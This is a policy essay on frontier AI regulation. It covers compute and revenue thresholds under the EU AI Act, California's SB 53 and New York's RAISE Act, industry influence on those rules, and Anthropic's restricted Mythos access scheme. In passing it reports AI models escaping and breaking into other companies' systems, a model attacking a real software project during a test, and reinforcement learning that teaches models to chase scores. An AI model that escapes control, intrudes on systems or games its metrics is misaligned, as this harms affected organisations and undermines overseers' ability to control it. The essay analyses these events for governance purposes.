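AI companies that test their own models also face costs if they report a high risk. The German banks estimated their risk well when nothing depended on the answer. This supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its old thresholds, which was that expensive consequences discourage a company from finding that it has crossed one. But an estimate with no consequences doesn't protect anybody. The output floor keeps the consequences and limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate.

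An equivalent floor for AI would be a set of safeguards that a company must have whatever its own tests find. Bank regulators can calculate their floor because the standard approach gives them a second figure for the risk of every loan. There is no agreed second figure for how dangerous an AI model is, so a floor would probably have to apply to security and monitoring directly.

The Committee's exercise with the hypothetical loans would also transfer fairly easily to AI. Several companies and outside testers could assess the same model without knowing each other's results. A large spread would show how much the results depended on who did the testing, but not whose result was right.

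The main difference is that people can count defaults, and the German finding rests on roughly 6,200 of them. Suppose an AI company estimates that each of its models has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. If ten such models run for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 99% if the company is right and 90% if it is wrong. A record without catastrophes would therefore give outsiders almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right, and waiting for a catastrophe to find out is unacceptable. Outsiders can count smaller failures, such as break-ins during tests or dangerous abilities that a company's tests missed and someone else found later. Those are worth recording, but a company that predicts small failures well could still be wrong about large ones.

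Banks also needed a supervisor's approval before they could rely on a model, and had to validate it every year. Under its own safety framework, an AI company can design, apply and change a test without anyone's permission. The banks' underestimates got past stronger checks than most AI companies' tests face. This does not mean that AI companies understate risk by more. A bank can hold slightly less capital with every small reduction in its estimate, while an AI company benefits from a lower result mainly when a model is close to a threshold. Outsiders should probably look hardest at results just below a threshold.

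Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors build the tests would have solved the problem in banking, because banks would adapt their behaviour to any fixed risk model, whoever wrote it. Their own method instead suggests inferring a firm's private judgment from what it does with its own money. An AI company reveals something about its trust in a model when it decides how much of its own code and data the model can access, though it may be careless with those too.

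### How banks' models fare on the four questions

Supervisors judged banks' ability to estimate risk far more carefully than anyone judged capability for the EU's expert group or the Seoul commitments. They examined track records and data, and could refuse approval. But they had no comparable test for whether a bank would estimate risk as carefully once its capital requirement depended on the result.

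The banks had to build and maintain expensive risk systems and correct any model whose estimates did not match later defaults. In return, they could set the main input to their own capital requirements, though not the formula. The results were worse where banks had more discretion. Under the advanced approach, they assigned lower risk weights than under the simpler one, although their actual losses were higher.

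The policy worked fairly well for measuring relative risk, but its protection against losses fell short, by tens of billions of euros in one country.

Large banks gained market share from the rules and had helped to write them. Their influence did not come from size alone. The five American banks that Lall judged most influential on Basel II held only 36% of the country's deposits, and he attributes their success to knowing the Committee's agenda early. The main checks came late. Outsiders used the Bundesbank's register to measure the problem years afterwards, and regulators agreed on the floor ten years after German banks began using their models. The floor will not apply in full in the EU until 2030, if it survives the current review.

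## Laws that put extra duties on the largest AI developers

Legislators who regulate advanced AI set a threshold, usually for the computation used to train a model or the developer's yearly revenue, and place extra duties on companies above it. This test is quicker than the one used by bank supervisors, who spent years checking whether each bank could model its own risk.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, and each adjustment takes additions and multiplications. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

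A compute threshold lets officials apply the capacity principle without interviewing anyone. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that can pay for one can probably pay for safety staff too. More compute has usually produced more capable models. Developers can also count operations during training, before anyone can test the finished model. But compute is at best a rough guide to who can make a model safe.

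### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. A higher tier covers models with "systemic risk", which are about as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm across the EU. The Commission presumes that a model belongs in this tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, including later stages such as fine-tuning.

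A company whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the tier, for example because a large number of businesses use it. Companies with models in the tier must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

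The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its AI Office can demand documents, examine the models themselves and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but this does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

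California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

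All frontier developers, not only the large ones, must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must also report safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the Office an assessment of the risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months (National Law Review).

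The frameworks concern catastrophic risk, which under the law covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large developer has to follow the framework it has published, but it may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So Anthropic was free to drop its pledge to pause when it did so in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

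New York's RAISE Act began with stricter terms. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced its test for large developers with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

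New York kept one power that California lacks. Its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
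|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who enforces | European Commission's AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |
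| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The maximum penalties favour big companies in all three places. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company above the $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the flat figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million and is harshest for the smallest firms in the tier. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

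### What each line misses

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below the American threshold (Kaplan, 2026). His co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some took far fewer operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

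SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained one model above the law's compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. But the law requires reports and risk assessments only for frontier models, so it would not require them for most of what Anthropic released this year. Anthropic publishes reports on its main models anyway, but another company with equally efficient methods could choose not to.

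McCandlish added that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the rules because they rely on a compute threshold. Another reason is probably how the state laws define a reportable incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that most kinds must involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A model that escapes and breaks into another company's systems without causing such harm might not count, however much compute went into it.

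When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals' because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently, but he concedes that the company cannot see its rivals' figures.

A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which the EU already uses, would cover many of the Claude models that the American laws miss, but it also has gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold. This Chinese model was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American technology investors in January 2025. Only a decision by the European Commission could have put a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the higher tier.

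Better training methods will widen such gaps. Suppose developers get three times as much out of each operation every year, as in the earlier example of ordinary progress. A dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year. Models with that capability could be trained below the American threshold almost at once and below the EU's after a little more than two years. If the thresholds stay fixed, cheaper computing will also gradually bring smaller firms under the laws, because they will be able to afford larger training runs.

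Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a model is above the compute threshold. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish says that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. Anyone who relied on those estimates would have thought that the American laws covered some models that they did not cover. A company's revenue is much easier to verify, since accountants audit it.

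#### Would another measure do better?

Kaplan's article replied to OpenAI's proposal to limit models by their perplexity. Perplexity is based on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. This loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan compared for OpenAI's models, with scores from an index of overall capability.

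| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was clearly more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet went from 130 to 140 on the index with nearly the same loss. Kaplan also warns that developers would learn to game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. A limit on compute has some of the same weakness, but it at least includes the operations spent on reinforcement learning if the law counts all stages of training, as the EU and California do.

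Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. This would track danger better than any single number. But someone has to choose the benchmarks and judge the results, and the companies have the most practice at both. The Basel Committee faced a similar choice between fixed risk weights and banks' own risk models.

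A sensible compromise is to use a compute threshold only to decide which developers to examine, and to let a public body add models that fall below it but also warrant scrutiny. The EU's law works this way, and the Commission can also change the threshold. In California, only the legislature can change it.

The revenue threshold misses other cases. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and have only the lighter duties. Legislators may accept that to help new competitors, but it makes little sense as a judgment about danger, because a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make its model safer.

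### Relief for small firms, and who asked for it

The best argument for limiting extra duties to large developers is that uniform rules cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If a law's paperwork cost every developer $2 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million and 0.4% for one that earns $500 million.

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence about what happens when a law covers small businesses as well as large ones. It took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with technology such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large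 ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones.

This evidence is only moderately useful for AI. The overall rise in concentration among website suppliers had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most. Privacy law also gives websites a special reason to prefer a few big suppliers, since each extra company that handles personal data adds legal risk. Still, the two studies' findings are consistent, and they give legislators a decent reason to spare small developers extra duties.

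California, however, loosened its bill more than was needed to spare smaller startups. In July 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening them. By September the threshold was $500 million. The committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and a state department now sends the legislature annual recommendations instead.

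The audits would have applied to the largest developers, and a company with $300 million in revenue is hardly a small startup. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies had lobbied to weaken the bill. Arguments about small firms can help large ones win concessions, because small firms attract more sympathy.

The right revenue threshold is still in dispute. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, set a minimum of $50 million in revenue for any frontier developer and kept $500 million for large ones. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the higher threshold would capture firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The list is short enough for the regulator and each company on it to know each other.

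### Who wrote the EU's code of practice

The AI Act states its duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign have to convince the AI Office by other means.

The Commission let almost anyone with a relevant interest take part in developing the code, and nearly 1,000 participants joined, including companies, academics, civil society groups and rights holders. It chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, many of them academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and published the final code in July 2025. In the EU's earlier expert group, company representatives were among the authors and could keep words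 out of the text.

Developers of general-purpose models still had more access than others, because they could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against undue lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this was privileged access. They said most other participants sat in large online meetings where they could do little more than type questions and vote for each other's. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to a draft of the code that made it optional for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

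The workshops had a fair reason behind them, because only a handful of companies would have to follow the safety chapter and they knew which tests were practical. But the workshops also gave those with the most to gain from an easy code the best chance to argue that a strict one was impractical. Publishing the minutes and giving critics equal time would have reduced this advantage while still drawing on the companies' knowledge.

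The final code was a compromise. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to choose which to pursue. They must usually involve outside evaluators and must send the AI Office a report on each model. They define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, much as they do in their voluntary frameworks, but the Office can now challenge their decisions.

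Some companies thought even this too strict. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These refusals are evidence that the industry did not simply write its own rules, though weaker evidence than they seem, since a company can shape a text for months and still reject it.

American officials have been less open about who helps them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House shared its draft safety standards with the leading laboratories for comment in July 2026, but the public had seen no draft by the end of the month. In October Politico obtained a confidential proposal that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot,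 *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). These figures match the definition in SB 53, where one state adopted them for a reporting duty, but Anthropic's proposal would use them to limit the government's power to stop a release.

People also move between the companies and the institutions that study them. *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to carrying out SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, is a careful defence of the law. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives the companies' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the text. But few people understand frontier AI policy, and the companies can pay them more than anyone else can.

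### Does regulation entrench the largest firms?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against licensing AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He warned that if a government lets only approved companies build powerful models, those companies will hold the power, and fewer outsiders will be able to study the models or develop defences against them. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open. His worry had a basis, because OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

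David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has made a cruder version of the argument. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that takes his side. A year later he objected that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover startups far smaller than the leading companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

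Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold will cover small firms as computing gets cheaper. This is a reason to add a revenue threshold or have legislators revisit the number, but it doesn't weaken the case for regulating the leading developers. To support his charge of regulatory capture, Sacks also needs to explain why Anthropic would propose a threshold that it expects to cover more of its own models than its rivals'. A rich company could gain from a law that its poorer competitors find harder to meet, but a size threshold mostly prevents this by exempting those competitors.

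Howard's objection has little force against the three laws enacted so far, which are not licensing laws. Neither California nor New York requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no duty to publish a framework. In the EU, a systemic-risk model can go on sale without prior permission, although the Commission can order its withdrawal afterwards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a small firm that adapts another company's model normally becomes responsible for the whole model only if the changes take more than a third of the original's training compute.

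It matters much more for the proposals in the US Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the one that Howard's argument fits. It would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so companies would have to bear the delay and expense of approval to compete. The harm to newcomers would depend on how many models counted as advanced and how long reviews took. A three-month review would reduce sales at a company with ten products but could put a company with one product out of business.

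Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. An earlier version from July would have based audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have had the government license the auditors. Licensing auditors is less dangerous to competition than licensing developers, but it can still produce a bottleneck, because a few approved auditors would have a strong incentive to serve their largest clients first.

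According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law signed in September 2026 will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and forbids them to audit a company in which they have an interest. Audits are voluntary, but having one can reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm. The law could still favour large developers, because they will easily afford an audit while small ones may go without.

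The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government would not have to depend on auditors whom the companies pay. Its evaluators would also gain knowledge that only the companies now have, which would make the government harder to capture.

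Two features of the draft could still strengthen the leaders. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a company with billions in cash can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a start-up. The government could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. Suppose that, on some agreed scale, the leader stands at 100 and a rival at 50, and neither may grow by more than 20% a year. If both grow at the limit, after four years the leader is at 207 and the rival at 104, so the rival is still half as capable. A fixed ceiling on capabilities would instead let the rival catch up.

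Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the objection is serious. Preventing concentration is worth some delay, but a law that takes effect after the dangerous models arrive does nothing for safety or competition.

California may move sooner. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Unlike the EU's expert group, the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations include three professors and no current employee of a leading AI company. Standards for every company would close the gaps below the thresholds, but unless they are cheap to meet, they would also remove the relief that the revenue threshold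 gives small firms.

SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. This is in line with Persson and Hedlund's advice to raise the ability of weaker actors, because the cluster would let university researchers check claims that only the companies can check now. The plan still depends on the legislature providing the money.

### How threshold laws fare on the four questions

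Legislators judged capability by counting computing operations and revenue, and nobody examined whether the companies above the thresholds were good at safety. The test is quick and hard to dispute when the figures are known, but mostly only the companies know the compute figures.

Large developers must assess, publish, report and, in the EU, submit to inspection. They still decide how much risk to accept, within limits that the AI Office can contest but American states mostly cannot. Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies hold much of the expertise, while the state verifies their claims.

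It is too early to say much about how well these laws work. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four, and New York's law has not taken effect. The state laws were designed to gather evidence for later rules, not to prevent incidents such as those in 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems. Newsom's recommendations, which cite dozens of recent incidents, suggest that officials already think disclosure is insufficient. LegiScan's *Bill Text* of SB 53 shows that incident reports and companies' assessments of their internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, so officials can learn from them but researchers and voters cannot.

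The largest companies gained influence over the wording of the rules, and state and EU officials gained information and some power over the companies. Small developers avoided some costs but had little part in writing rules they may one day have to follow. The checks on the large developers are weaker than the duties suggest. According to Lawfare, a report by the group Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office with too few experts would have to rely heavily on what the companies tell it, even where the law allows it to inspect.

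## Restricted access to Claude Mythos in 2026

The threshold laws mostly leave developers free to decide who may use their models. Anthropic used that freedom to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software. It announced the scheme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

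A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use to crash it, steal data or take control of a machine. Developers fix it with a patch, which protects only people who install it. Attackers and defenders look for the same mistakes, so a model that is good at finding them helps both, and it matters who can use it first. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

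Glasswing applies the capacity principle twice. Anthropic decided who was fit to use the model because only Anthropic had it, and it chose organisations that could repair software many others depend on.

### How Anthropic chose the members

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic consulted US security agencies about this larger group, according to Fortune's *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

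On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, and many companies and non-profits whose code others build on. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

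The 100-million test is a sensible way to find where one repair does the most good, since fixing code that runs on a billion devices helps all their owners. But it favours organisations with customers in many countries or in very large ones. No EU member state has 100 million inhabitants, so a company that serves only one of them cannot pass, however badly an attack would damage that country. A power company whose failure would black out all of Portugal would fall short by about 90 million people. Anthropic applied the figure to most members, not all, so it could make exceptions, but it did not publish rules for them.

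Members gained other advantages besides safer software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, or $2 million each if split equally among the first 50. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to work with the model before their smaller competitors had seen it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, which made them its business partners. Any serious attempt to secure the world's software would include these three, but because of those business ties, outsiders have to take Anthropic's selection largely on trust.

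The members' early agreements with Anthropic also included confidentiality terms. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic loosened these in May so that members could share what they found with other companies, governments and the press. Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. The change helped outsiders, because a flaw that one member finds often affects non-members too.

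### Finding flaws and fixing them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. By convention, researchers keep a new vulnerability private for up to 90 days so that attackers cannot use it before a patch exists.

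Anthropic published fuller figures for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself.

| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
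| Patched | 75 |

The model was fairly reliable. About 91% of the findings that people checked were real flaws, although only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Far fewer flaws got through the later steps, in which people write reports, design patches and test them. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, a total that includes some they asked to receive before anyone had checked them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

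The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it troubling that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic had explained the low number by saying that many reports were less than 90 days old and that its count missed patches maintainers had issued without an announcement. It also conceded that the model was adding work to an already overloaded system. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because nearly all the evidence of the project's success comes from Anthropic and the organisations it chose.

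The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing, independent researchers had only public models and could not use Mythos to study its effect on defence.

Outsiders benefited mainly as users of the repaired software. Everyone with an up-to-date Firefox has Mozilla's 271 fixes. People who update late benefit less and may be worse off for a while, because attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes. A small hospital with one overworked technician has more patches to install than before and no better way to install them.

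Suppose a volunteer project and a large company each receive 60 reports of serious flaws, and attackers will have an equally good model in eight months. The volunteers fix 5 flaws a month, so 20 remain when attackers get the model. The company fixes 30 a month and finishes in two months. If a grant let the volunteers fix 10 a month, they would finish in six months. The same head start therefore helps stronger organisations more, and helping weaker ones make repairs can matter more than further scanning.

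Anthropic at first gave far more in credits for using the model ($100 million) than it gave to open-source security organisations ($4 million). The balance shifted somewhat on 21 August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. That day Mythos 5, the successor model, also became available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. Claude Security was open to Anthropic's Enterprise customers at the time, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports, which let many more businesses use the model this way without joining Glasswing.

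### The argument for a head start

The case for restriction rests on Anthropic's forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without protection against misuse. If Anthropic had kept Mythos from everyone, the flaws would have stayed in place until then. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write the patches and persuade millions of people to install them. Restricted access gives defenders time to do this before other companies have similar models.

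The forecast seems to have been about right. By the autumn OpenAI's Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Chinese developers were further behind. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a finding by the UK institute that the two leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. Counting from April, that lag would bring a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. But the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on a benchmark for developing exploits, so the lag in this skill may be longer.

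These dates both strengthen and limit the argument. A head start of several months is valuable, but once it ends, restriction by one company protects nobody. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, nobody can recall it. Glasswing's value is therefore roughly the repairs that its members and the people who depend on them made before the alternatives arrived, which is why the slow patching matters so much.

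Restricting access keeps a model from criminals, but it does not stop the model from causing harm when trusted users run it. In a July test at the UK AI Security Institute, about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

### Large firms first, and the wait in Europe

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. If 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 Glasswing members were 0.1% of that total. Keeping the group small can be justified for a few months, because each extra member increases the risk that access leaks. But when there are so few places, companies admitted earlier gain a commercial advantage. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI kingmakers because they now help decide which security companies can use the best tools. OpenAI runs a similar scheme,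 vetting researchers and organisations before giving them a less restricted version of its model.

Restricting access also favoured the United States and its closest partner, the United Kingdom. Before June, no other organisation in Europe had early access, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. That excluded ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which advises 27 governments on the problem that Mythos made more urgent. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic at one point declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model.

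At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The agency did not start testing until September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to long negotiations over the terms and to American export controls. ENISA received Mythos 5 for defensive use only, and not the newer Mythos 5.1. The Commission is preparing its own secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, but it will help only if companies supply models to test on it.

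ENISA had expertise, a public mandate and the Commission's support, but it still waited several months for access because it lacked control over the model and a say in American policy. Poorer countries have less of both, which is part of the wider question of who is heard in AI governance.

Governments increasingly regulate who may use a model and for what, so companies have to monitor users, judge their intentions and stop misuse. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Andrew Reddie, a commentator on technology policy, argues that this makes private firms the gatekeepers of strategically important technology, although their commercial incentives may not match the public interest. Anthropic seems to have seen this problem. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be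 the best long-term home for such work, but no such body runs the access scheme today.

### A voluntary order

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its new members, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, would use the test results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the scheme, developers would give the government such a model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company received it. They could also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

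A classified test is hard to game and keeps attackers from learning what officials worry about, but it is also hard to contest. Any developer can count its training operations to work out whether California's law applies, but no outsider can check whether the NSA's threshold is reasonable. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the order puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products, and that companies could come to feel they have to follow the order's voluntary arrangements.

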